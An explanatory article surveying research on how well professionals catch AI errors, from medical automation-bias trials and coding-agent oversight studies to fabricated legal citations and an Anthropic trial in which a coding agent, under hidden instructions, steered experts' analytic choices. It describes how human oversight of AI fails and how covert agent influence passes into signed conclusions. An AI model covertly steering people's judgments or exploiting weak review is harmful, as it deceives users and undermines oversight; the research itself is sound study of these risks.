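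In this study, an LLM's response counted as "biased" if it left out the correct diagnosis. After such a response, the odds that a doctor's answer stayed the same or got worse were 46 times as high as after other responses. This is much weaker evidence of harm than it sounds, because the confidence interval runs from about 6 to almost 5,900 and the outcome combines doctors who got worse with doctors who didn't improve. A response that omits the correct diagnosis is unlikely to help a doctor reach it, so much of the effect may be a lack of help rather than harm. The doctors rated these responses as less useful, but only after learning the correct diagnosis, so their ratings don't show that they had noticed the omission.

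Chance can also affect which doctors get a useful list. Yu and colleagues ran seven models five times each on the records of 158 patients. ChatGPT-o1-preview was the most accurate and included the correct diagnosis 70% of the time. ChatGPT-4o was the least stable, with an average overlap of 0.15 between its lists for the same patient, on a scale where 1 means two lists contain the same diagnoses.

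### When the AI gets worse

A reviewer who signs off the same system's work every day also needs to notice if the system starts to fail. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) simulated such a failure in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They describe their 48 participants as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help.

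The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, but they edited its recommendations so that it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a visual display of a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last ten. At first they would have done better by accepting every recommendation. Later they were more accurate than the AI, so they were correcting some of its errors, but they were less accurate than participants who classified the same sounds without it.

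Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so accuracy there is the same as the catch rate. Participants caught 58% of the errors, but because there were only two possible answers, they would have caught about half by tossing a coin.

Half the participants classified each recording themselves before they saw the recommendation, and could then change their answer. Schlicker and colleagues expected this form of cognitive forcing to help participants catch errors. But this group was right on 52% of the last ten recordings, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. The standard deviations imply a standard error of about 7 points for this gap, so chance could explain it, but there is no evidence here that judging first helped.

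The judge-first group's accuracy before seeing the recommendation did not fall significantly over the four blocks, even though the mismatched displays were already present in the last one. This also shows that the recordings had not become much harder. Some participants therefore changed a correct answer after seeing the recommendation.

Only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned the AI's declining reliability when the researchers asked an open question afterwards, and 18 did when asked directly about changes in the system. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. A real malfunction might be harder to notice, because it could be subtle or come and go, and a busy doctor would have less attention to spare. But the doctor could examine the patient and look at other test results, which the participants could not do.

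Doctors can also check an AI's advice against what happens to their patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments on this, with 223 participants in total who identified themselves as physicians on a recruitment website. Each participant saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, decided whether to give each one a drug, and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive.

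The labels had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, participants rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| Experiment | AI's label | Patients treated | Average rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works | Highly sensitive | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
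| Drug works | Less sensitive | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Drug does nothing | Highly sensitive | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Drug does nothing | Less sensitive | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians treated the "highly sensitive" patients much more often and rated the drug about 20 points more effective for them. By following the labels, they also limited the evidence that could have corrected them. In the first experiment, a typical physician treated 27 of the 30 patients with the favourable label and so saw only three go without the drug. A credit officer who rejects every loan the AI marks as doubtful has the same problem, because she never finds out which of those borrowers would have repaid.

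The recoveries were weaker evidence against the labels than one might expect from the experiment's design. A typical physician in the first experiment treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. Even if patients in both groups are equally likely to recover, the recovery rates in groups that small will typically differ by about 14 percentage points by chance. A physician who trusted the AI at the start could reasonably still partly believe it at the end. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't fully separate bias from sensible deference, because the physicians knew nothing else about the disease.

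The physicians' belief that the useless drug worked is harder to defend, but the AI may not have caused it. People often credit an ineffective treatment when most patients recover anyway, and the experiment had no group without labels. The difference in ratings between the two labels is better evidence of the AI's influence.

### Trials in which AI support improved results

Despite these failures, doctors may still do better with AI overall. The strongest evidence comes from a Swedish breast-screening trial, whose final results Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported mammogram reading or to standard reading by two radiologists.

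AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, according to Sánchez's summary. Another 1.55 cancers per 1,000 were found between screening rounds in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group, a difference that could be due to chance. Sensitivity was therefore 80.5% with AI (6.4 out of 7.95) and 73.8% without it. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer, and AI support reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

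A low catch rate is compatible with this result. The trial compared two ways of running a screening programme and did not measure how often radiologists corrected the AI's mistakes, so it does not show how well a radiologist's sign-off protects a woman whose cancer the AI has missed. If the AI points out enough cancers that two radiologists would have missed, screening improves even if radiologists using the AI overlook more of the cancers it misses, as the NHS readers did. A hospital deciding whether to adopt such a system should give the Swedish trial more weight than any experiment with planted errors, because it followed real patients. But the trial covered only one country and one AI system, and did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the diagnosis of cancers that would never have caused harm.

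AI also helped in a colonoscopy trial with 685 patients that Sánchez reviews. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 54.8% of patients when software marked suspicious tissue during the procedure, compared with 40.4% without it. Sánchez suggests that AI helps more in such tasks because the doctor can check a marked spot just by looking at it, whereas checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the small gain in the GPT-4 trial.

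Doctors in that trial also left much of the AI's ability unused. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, while doctors who could consult it scored 76%. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists read 200 heart scans, half of which showed a severe narrowing of the aortic valve. Working alone, they misdiagnosed 20.6% of the severe cases. The AI had assigned a high probability of severe narrowing to every one of those cases, but its help reduced the cardiologists' misdiagnosis rate only slightly.

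A doctor who ignores the AI completely can therefore have a high catch rate and still lose the benefit of its correct answers. Medical Economics describes a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments that found a similar loss. When the AI alone was better than the people alone, pairing them led to worse results than using the AI alone. Pairing improved results when the people alone were better than the AI.

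### From planted errors to ordinary practice

Planted-error experiments usually contain far more errors than a working system would make. In the mammography experiment, 30% of the suggestions in the main set were wrong. If radiologists miss three-quarters of wrong suggestions, an error rate of 30% leaves mistakes in about 22% of their ratings, while a rate of 2% leaves them in 1.5%. The experiment can therefore show that radiologists are susceptible to bad advice, but not how many patients it would affect.

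Some systems in real use do make that many mistakes. Sánchez cites an independent evaluation of a model that hundreds of US hospitals had adopted to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model missed two-thirds of the cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false.

The AI's error rate may also affect how carefully people check its suggestions. Someone who sees a wrong suggestion in every third or fourth case has more chances to become suspicious than a radiologist who sees one a month. The experiments may therefore overstate both the number of errors that reach patients and the share that reviewers catch. It is unclear how much they overstate the share caught, since most participants in the heart-sound trial noticed nothing even when the AI was always wrong.

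The results also depend on which errors the researchers chose. Qazi and colleagues planted errors in only three cases, and errors in another three might have been much easier or harder to spot. Recruiting more doctors would not solve this problem. Small samples add to the uncertainty, with 27 radiologists in the mammography experiment, 44 doctors in the Qazi trial and 48 participants in the heart-sound trial. Professionals missed many wrong recommendations in all these experiments, but the results don't provide a catch rate that a hospital or bank could apply to its own staff.

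Participants in an experiment also know that no patient will suffer if they are wrong, which may make them less careful. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) supports this concern. It counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay and had no stake in the decisions, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Two more tested people with relevant expertise, but on tasks outside their work.

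Three studies found automation bias among experts doing realistic tasks, but the evidence was much weaker. All four studies that found no bias used experts and realistic tasks. The survey's breakdown adds up to ten studies with automation bias instead of nine, and a small study may fail to detect a bias that exists. Still, the pattern is a good reason not to apply error rates from crowd workers to doctors or auditors. But in the mammography experiment, radiologists doing a familiar task still failed to catch most of the wrong suggestions.

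Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that the usual measures, such as trust, reliance and performance on the AI's own task, often fail to capture when an AI is useful to clinicians. For example, a doctor might reject the AI's diagnosis but order a useful test because of something else the AI listed. An experiment that scores only the final diagnosis would miss that benefit.

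In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with an LLM playing difficult patients. An AI assistant followed each conversation and suggested diagnoses, but the doctors could see its suggestions only in randomly chosen consultations. The researchers did not plant errors in the suggestions. The doctors' top three diagnoses included the correct one in 74.6% of consultations where they could see the suggestions and 62.3% where they could not. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

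When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations where the doctor could see it and 38.8% where it was hidden. The 17-percentage-point difference could be due to chance. The matches with hidden suggestions can't be automation bias, because the doctor and the AI made the same mistake independently, perhaps misled by the same symptoms. The researchers' best estimate is that seeing the suggestion accounted for less than a third of the 55.8%. Without the hidden suggestions for comparison, they might have attributed all of it to the AI.

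## Do reviewers catch errors in longer analyses, code and reports?

In most of the medical experiments, the reviewer had a single recommendation to accept or reject. An AI agent can also produce a whole loan model, program or long report, and whoever signs it is responsible for many smaller decisions the AI made. A mistake in any of them can leave the final product looking normal. At the bank, the AI might assume that the bank recovers 60% of every bad property loan when the files suggest 40%. It might drop a dozen loans while merging two spreadsheets, or take a valuation from a document about a different building. The memo would still have a plausible total and a clear explanation.

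*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a conceptual paper on AI agents, calls this problem "compression". The user receives a concise result that can hide where the decisive action occurred. For example, the conclusions of Cui and Alexander's agents could depend on how the code sorted records with the same date.

### The cost of checking

To find such an error, a reviewer has to check the steps behind the result. Suppose the memo covers 40 loans and checking one against its file takes half an hour. The officer could check six loans in three hours, but checking all 40 would take 20 hours, perhaps as long as making the estimate herself.

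If she picks the six at random and the AI made a mistake on one loan, she has a 15% chance of checking that loan. If it made the same mistake on five loans, she has a 58% chance of checking at least one of them. Spot checks are much better at finding repeated mistakes than isolated ones. She is more likely to find a costly mistake if she starts with the largest loans, but a small loan that the AI left out of the memo will not be in her sample.

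*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes this argument more generally. As automation gets cheaper and experts stay scarce, checking some tasks can become too expensive to be worthwhile, even though it is technically possible, and firms then have an incentive to use the work unchecked. This is a theoretical model, but software developers already face the problem. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes a project in which nobody could realistically read all the code, so it had to rely on other controls, including automated checks and reviewing agents. The paper compares this with early compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions. Once programmers could no longer check every instruction, they relied more on test suites and mathematical proofs.

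When people do review AI-written code, it seems to take them more effort. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on code written by people. The extra rounds could mean the code had more problems or was harder to follow.

### Fewer corrections at similar accuracy

Giving reviewers an AI assistant is an obvious way to reduce the work of checking. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested this on 3,957 items related to overseeing AI. The tasks included answering factual questions, judging whether an AI was being deceptive, and deciding whether an agent's plan was dangerous. The 416 raters made 35,613 judgments. Three raters judged each item under each of three conditions, and their most common answer counted as the group's answer.

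The raters had no help in one condition. In another, they saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet in random order, each with a short rationale. In the third, Gemini split the task into smaller ones and filled in its high-confidence answers, which the raters could edit.

| | Candidate answers (Sonnet) | Smaller tasks (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy without help | 62.5% | 62.5% |
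| Overall accuracy with help | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Accuracy without help where the model was wrong | 36.7% | 36.2% |
| Accuracy with help where the model was wrong | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| Change where the model was right | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |

Overall accuracy barely changed because the gains and losses nearly cancelled. Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of the items, so a drop of 16.1 points on those items lowered overall accuracy by 5.6 points, while a rise of 7.3 points on the rest added 4.8. An organisation that tracked only overall accuracy would see almost no change, even though its reviewers were correcting far fewer of the model's mistakes.

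The result doesn't prove that the help caused the drop. Shi and colleagues tested the three conditions in separate studies, and their records do not show that they assigned raters at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. They recruited the raters through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, so the results may not apply to professionals working in their own field.

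The percentages are not exact catch rates, because "wrong" refers to the answer each model gave in a separate test, not to the advice the raters saw. On two sets of factual questions, the models could search the web during that test but not when advising the raters, so some of the advice may have been worse than the test answers.

Most of the items were also short, and 746, about a fifth, involved an agent's plans or actions. On detailed plans that were unsafe, the raters were right 89.7% of the time without help, 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with smaller tasks. Help made them better at recognising safe plans, so it seems to have made them more willing to approve plans in general.

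Showing raters several candidate answers did not stop them from choosing Sonnet's top answer when it was wrong. When another candidate was right, only 11% of the raters who chose a candidate picked the right one on a test of whether an AI was lying, and 16% did on a test of which reply a user would prefer. Choosing a candidate at random would have been right at least a third of the time. The raters did not know which answer was Sonnet's top one, so they may have found its rationale the most persuasive, or the same features of the case may have led both the raters and Sonnet to the wrong answer.

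Unaided raters could add information to a model's judgments, because their errors were less correlated with a model's (0.41) than Sonnet's were with Gemini's (0.60). By the formula for effective votes, a model and a group of people are worth about 1.4 independent voters, and the two models about 1.25. Someone who always knew whether to trust Sonnet or the unaided raters would have been right on 78.0% of the items, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. Shi and colleagues tried many automatic ways of choosing between them, mostly based on how confident each was, but on average these did no better than always using whichever was more accurate overall.

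### Where oversight of a coding agent broke down

A catch rate doesn't show why a reviewer missed an error. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) recorded what 36 people, most with intermediate Python skills, did while overseeing a coding agent. Each participant completed six short tasks in which the agent wrote a function and the participant decided whether it was ready to hand over.

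The researchers made the agent's code correct in two tasks and obviously broken in two. In the other two, it had a silent defect, a mistake that passed the automatic checks. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality. In one task, the function was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

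Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). The table shows how far their checking got.

| Stage | Tasks that reached it |
|---|---|
| Participant received code with a silent defect | 71 |
| Did something beyond the required automatic check | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

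Participants fixed the other two defects without going through all these stages. Of the 43 failures, 29 happened before the participant had checked anything specific to the task. In six of these, the participant relied on the automatic check alone, and in the other 23 the participant added only a general check, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own code. In five of the remaining failures, the participant had produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise what it meant.

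Participants did some extra checking in 92% of the tasks, so a log of the reviewer's activity would be a poor measure of the quality of the review. Their confidence was also a poor measure, since in 34 of the 43 failures they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, but some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the code.

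Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. One participant said they accepted the code because redoing the work independently would take too long.

Participants also fixed more of the silent defects after seeing their results, going from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three. They did not check more often in the second half, but more of their checks addressed the specific task, and they were better at recognising a defect. Practice may explain some of the improvement.

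An obvious failure may also have made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. When a silent defect came right after obviously broken code, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 tasks. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence that one piece of correct code restores complacency.

The 39% depends heavily on the defects the researchers chose, because the share that participants fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. The tasks were also much smaller than a real software project, and participants knew that nobody would use the code. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) similarly criticizes most controlled studies of oversight for using artificial checking tasks.

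Showing reviewers an agent's work more clearly may not make them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had people look for errors in the answers of an agent that operates a computer. A new interface spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but the interface had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

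### One scientist and a team of agents

Errors that arise during real work are harder to count than planted ones. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) reports a count of such errors from three experiments at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States. One scientist directed a team of AI agents that studied films of nanoparticles with an intense X-ray beam. A lead agent passed work to specialised agents, which ran the instrument, analysed the data, chose where to measure next and wrote reports. The researchers kept all the messages and used AI models to work out who had introduced each error and who had noticed it first.

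| Experiment | Specialised agents' errors that someone caught | Scientist caught first | Lead agent caught first | Specialised agents caught first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 3 (12%) | 12 | 9 |
| 2 | 64 | 8 (12%) | 31 | 25 |
| 3 | 57 | 15 (26%) | 23 | 19 |

These percentages cover only the errors that came to light in the messages, so they are not catch rates. If the third experiment had as many unnoticed errors as noticed ones, the scientist would have caught 13% of the total instead of 26%. But the scientist might have noticed some of the other errors later if an agent had not found them first. The figures also come from one person using one system.

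Agents caught most of the errors that came to light. They mostly diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the scientist often caught a different kind of error by seeing that a result made no physical sense. In one case, the scientist had set the minimum distance between measurements to 0.01 mm, and the lead agent confirmed the setting. The scientist then saw on a plot that the measurements were still 0.05 mm apart, and one of the agents found that the program wasn't applying the setting. The agents also caught some of the scientist's mistakes, including a value that was wrong by a factor of ten.

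A person who receives only the final report has less evidence for finding errors. Luthra and colleagues cite an audit of AI systems that carry out research and write papers about it. The auditors often struggled to detect failures from the paper alone, but did much better when they also had the code and a full record of the work.

### When reviewers disagree about what is an error

The planted defects had an agreed right answer, but in ordinary professional work, competent reviewers may disagree about whether there is an error. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replayed real hospital admissions to several AI systems and asked them what tests, treatment and care they would recommend at each stage. No patient received care based on the answers. In a pilot, ten annotators with clinical backgrounds reviewed the same 50 decisions, which an AI judge had flagged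 as errors.

The researchers measured agreement with kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. If *p*o is the observed rate of agreement and *p*e the rate expected by chance, then:

**kappa = (*p*o − *p*e) / (1 − *p*e)**

The annotators' kappa was 0.28 for whether there was an error at all, 0.16 for the risk of moderate or severe harm, and 0.04 for whether the decision was unacceptable. Kappa can be this low even when annotators agree about most decisions. If two annotators each called 80% of the decisions errors, they would agree 68% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.28 would mean that they agreed 77% of the time. Because the AI judge had already selected the decisions as errors, the annotators may have given the same answer to many of them, which tends to lower kappa.

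Statisticians reviewing data analyses did not do much better. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), reviewers with PhD-level training judged whether 40 analyses by AI agents contained major methodological errors. Three people reviewed each analysis without knowing that an AI had produced it. Their agreement was 0.30 on a measure similar to kappa, equivalent to two reviewers agreeing on about 60% of the analyses. They saw a structured summary of each analysis, so they disagreed about the choice of method, not about mistakes in the code.

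On average, a reviewer passed 69% of these analyses. At the bank, whether a questionable analysis gets signed could therefore depend on which colleague reviews it, adding more noise to the signed conclusions. Some of the disagreement was probably about choices with several defensible answers. Disagreement also makes catch rates harder to interpret, because a reviewer who "misses" an error may not accept that it is one.

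Reviewers agree more about conclusions than about the steps leading to them. In the main part of their study, Chen and colleagues had three annotators rate every decision in 300 replayed cases. On a kappa-like measure, agreement was 0.63 on whether the final diagnosis was acceptable, but 0.28 on the clinical validity of individual decisions and 0.23 on their potential for harm.

A reviewer who checked only the final diagnosis would have missed many of the problems. At the main hospital, 55% of cases that ended in an acceptable diagnosis included at least one earlier decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm. Often the AI had failed to recommend an urgent test or treatment. The exact percentage depends on judgments of harm, and the annotators disagreed about these, although senior physicians settled the widest disagreements.

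Even when a reviewer notices an error, the AI may not fix it. Chen and colleagues took 150 decisions flagged as errors, gave the AI different kinds of feedback, and let it continue.

| Feedback to the AI | Original error gone at the next stage | New, unrelated risk within two stages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| "Not accepted, reconsider" | 24.8% | 19.7% |
| Explanation of the problem and the right action | 73.6% | 30.2% |

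Rejecting the decision without an explanation made almost no difference, so an officer who sends a memo back with "please look at this again" may get the same error in the next draft. A detailed correction worked much better but more often led to a new problem, perhaps because the AI kept following the correction after new test results had made it out of date. The officer would need to review the whole revised memo, not just the part she had corrected.

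### Signed errors outside the laboratory

In several public cases, professionals signed work with errors that a simple check would have caught. In Mata v. Avianca, a lawsuit against an airline, the lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for legal research, and the results included court decisions that did not exist. He asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and the answer was yes. His colleague Peter LoDuca read the filing for flow and grammar and signed it without looking up the cases. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

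A larger team made the same mistake in Lacey v. State Farm, an insurance case in California. One lawyer used AI to prepare an outline and sent it to colleagues at another firm, who put the material into a brief without checking it. Each lawyer could have assumed a colleague had checked the citations. About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited decisions did not exist. Michael Wilner, the retired judge overseeing part of the case, wrote that the citations had persuaded or at least intrigued him until he looked them up. In May 2025 he ordered the firms to pay about $31,000.

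In the third case, the Australian government paid Deloitte, a consulting firm, about A$440,000 to review a system that automatically penalises people on unemployment benefits. After the government published the report in 2025, Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist. Deloitte issued a corrected version, in which it removed an invented quotation attributed to a court judgment and disclosed that its team had used an OpenAI model. It agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee but did not confirm that the AI had caused the errors. The government said the report's recommendations had not changed.

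Such cases prove that these failures happen, but not how often. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many AI-assisted documents professionals signed and how many of those contained serious errors, and nobody has counted either. A thousand known filings with invented citations would be 10% of 10,000 AI-assisted filings but only 0.01% of ten million. The cases also can't show what share of errors reviewers catch, because errors corrected before signing never become public.

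The known cases are also unrepresentative, because invented citations are probably exposed more often than other errors. An opposing lawyer or an academic can look up a citation in minutes and prove it is invented. If an AI made a poor assumption about how much a bank would recover from bad loans, an outsider would need the loan files to notice, and the bank could defend the assumption as a matter of judgment.

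Researchers can measure how often reviewers let bad AI advice through in a real deployment if they examine the advice whether or not anyone complains. Chen and colleagues cite a study that did this for an AI system in African primary care. Of 115 recommendations that the researchers considered actively harmful, 67 (58%) reached the final clinical record. Some clinicians might have reached the same conclusion without the AI, so the system did not necessarily cause all 67.

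## How much of an AI's arbitrary preference reaches the expert's conclusion?

The researchers in the African study could count bad recommendations because they could tell which were harmful. Many decisions in a professional analysis have no clear right or wrong answer. To estimate how much the bank will recover from bad property loans, the credit officer could use the last five years of losses, which reflect today's market, or the last twenty, which include a crash. Competent colleagues could defend either. If the AI uses five years and she accepts that choice, she hasn't missed an error, so nobody can calculate a catch rate for this decision.

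Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) points out that such choices depend on the experience and values of whoever makes them. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) describes an example among human researchers. Many teams analysed the same data to test whether immigration reduces support for social policy, and they reached different answers. A later analysis found that the researchers' prior beliefs explained much of the variation, because people with different beliefs chose different countries, survey years and statistical models.

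Researchers can measure pass-through without needing a right answer. They can randomly give some analysts an AI that favours one option and others an AI that favours the alternative, then see how often the choices they sign off differ. Choi and colleagues did this with savers and two investment recommendations. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin did it with experts in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, which the AI developer Anthropic published in October 2026.

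### A coin flip for each choice

The participants were 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effect of one thing on another. They worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to analyse data from Greenfields, a fictional farming cooperative. About 40% of its members had joined a subsidised advice service. The board wanted to know whether to extend the service to all farms or discontinue it. The threshold for extending it was a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%, but the board did not say how to measure productivity.

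Each analyst had to make four choices before reaching a recommendation. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the options, and a Chinese news article on the trial, *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (新智元, 2026), gives the share of analysts who chose the option their agent favoured.

| Choice | One option | The other option | Chose the agent's option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
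| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Farms count in proportion to production | 90% |
| Comparison method | Compare changes over time on enrolled and other farms | Compare the farms directly and adjust for their differences | 82% |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms only | The whole membership | 81% |

For each participant, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour on each choice, called its "lean". A fifth flip decided its lean on the recommendation. Hidden instructions told the agent to treat the lean as its own view, raise it at the relevant point in the analysis, and make the strongest case the data allowed. They also told it not to lie, falsify data or hide unfavourable results, and allowed it to drop the lean if the evidence clearly contradicted it. Participants did not know about the coin flips or the instructions.

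Across the four choices, analysts went with the agent's lean 86% of the time. That figure overstates the agent's influence, because an analyst who ignored the agent would still match a lean set by coin flip half the time. Herdagdelen and colleagues therefore calculated how much more often analysts chose an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative. The difference was 72 percentage points (95% confidence interval 60 to 83), which is the gap that would result if analysts chose an option 86% of the time when the agent favoured it and 14% of the time when it didn't.

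This directly measures pass-through. In effect, the coin determined 72% of the choices and the analysts made the other 28% themselves, half of which happened to match the coin. The 72% is about twice the 37% that Choi and colleagues found, but their savers had built a portfolio before seeing any advice and could move part of the way towards it, whereas an analyst has to pick one of two measures.

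In 38 cases, a participant took a side before the agent gave its opinion. They switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed and 6% of the time when it agreed. 新智元 describes one analyst who spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan. The agent wrote the code, then argued for a different option on two of the choices, and the analyst told the agent to use its own recommendation.

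According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, the effect did not reliably vary with experience, education, self-rated expertise or trust in AI. With only 50 participants, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit from experience.

### From four choices to one recommendation

The agent's lean on the recommendation itself had much less influence. When the agent favoured extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36% when it favoured discontinuing it. The registered analysis put the effect at 17 percentage points, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.069). The researchers also tested whether the agent could get analysts to recommend a policy that contradicted their own estimate. That effect was 23 points, also not statistically significant (p = 0.110).

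But by then the agent had already influenced the estimate. The researchers could predict 82% of the recommendations to extend or discontinue just from which way each of the four earlier choices leaned. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

The leans could predict so much because each choice moved the estimated gain by several percentage points, while the board's threshold was only one point wide. Suppose the estimate would be 3.5% if every choice fell halfway between its two options. Measuring yield per hectare adds 2 points, and measuring it per unit of cost subtracts 2. The comparison method moves the estimate up or down by 1.5 points, and the other two choices move it by 1 point each. These sizes are invented. The table shows two analysts who accept every suggestion from their agents. The two agents favour the same options except for the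 measure of productivity.

| Step | First analyst's estimate | Second analyst's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Measure of productivity | 5.5% (per hectare) | 1.5% (per unit of cost) |
| Direct comparison with adjustment | 7.0% | 3.0% |
| Whole membership | 6.0% | 2.0% |
| Every farm equal | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| Recommendation | Extend | Discontinue |

One coin flip moved the estimate across the threshold, though neither analyst made a mistake and neither agent had to argue for a recommendation.

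Real analysts don't accept every suggestion, so suppose they follow each lean independently 86% of the time and recommend extending the service whenever their estimate is above 3.5%. With the same invented sizes, the four leans would predict 82% of recommendations. The exact match with the trial is a coincidence, but the calculation shows that influence over the earlier choices is enough to produce a result like this.

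The 82% is less certain than the 72-point effect because it comes from at most 50 recommendations and an analysis the researchers did not plan in advance. The non-significant effect on the recommendation still shouldn't reassure the board, because an organisation that delegates the steps before a decision may have delegated most of the decision, even if a person makes the final choice.

### Two analysts with the same data

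The coin flip can stand in for model noise. If the bank runs an agent twice and the agent happens to favour five years of losses in one run and twenty in the other, an officer who receives either draft is in the same position as a Greenfields analyst.

Suppose two analysts receive the same data, and each independently follows their AI agent's preference 86% of the time on every choice. If their agents favour the same option, the analysts will agree on that choice 76% of the time, because both follow the preference (74%) or both reject it (2%). If the agents favour opposite options, the analysts will agree only 24% of the time. The analysts have a 6% chance of making the same four choices if a separate coin flip sets each agent's preference on each choice, compared with 33% if the agents have identical preferences.

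The coin flips probably exaggerate how much this agent's preferences would vary on their own. *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (KIberblick, 2026), a German article on the trial, reports that the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs without assigned leans. Two such runs would choose the same set at least 83% of the time, compared with 3% for two agents with separate coin flips. Other tasks leave more room for noise. Gao and Xiao's agents, for example, split over whether to measure trading volume in dollars or in shares.

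A consistent preference still reaches the analyst, but as a bias that all the agent's users share. IT之家 reports that the researchers warned of a "false consensus" if many teams rely on one model.

An analyst may not be able to replace the agent's preferences with her own just by describing her beliefs. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* reports that two coding agents' average estimates barely changed, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations, when the agents were given an anti-immigration view before analysing the immigration data. The view also did not lead them to the methods that people who held it had chosen. This is good protection against a client who wants a particular answer, but if the analyst accepts the agent's methods, the choices won't reflect her judgment either.

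### What the analysts said afterwards

After the task, the researchers asked participants why they had chosen each option over the alternative. Participants could not look back at their conversations with the agent. They remembered most of their choices accurately, but 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

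The 15% is weaker evidence of unawareness than it appears, because participants were asked for their reasons, not where they got them. A doctor explaining a prescription doesn't usually name the textbook. Participants probably also knew some of the repeated arguments already, since anyone trained in causal inference knows the usual case for each comparison method. Near-identical wording is harder to explain by prior knowledge.

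In response to a separate question about whose recommendation it was, 52% of participants considered it more their own than the agent's, including 35% who considered it mostly or entirely their own. They may have meant that they had read the arguments, agreed with them and accepted responsibility, which could be true even if a coin flip determined what they agreed with. None of them suspected that the agent's position had been set in advance.

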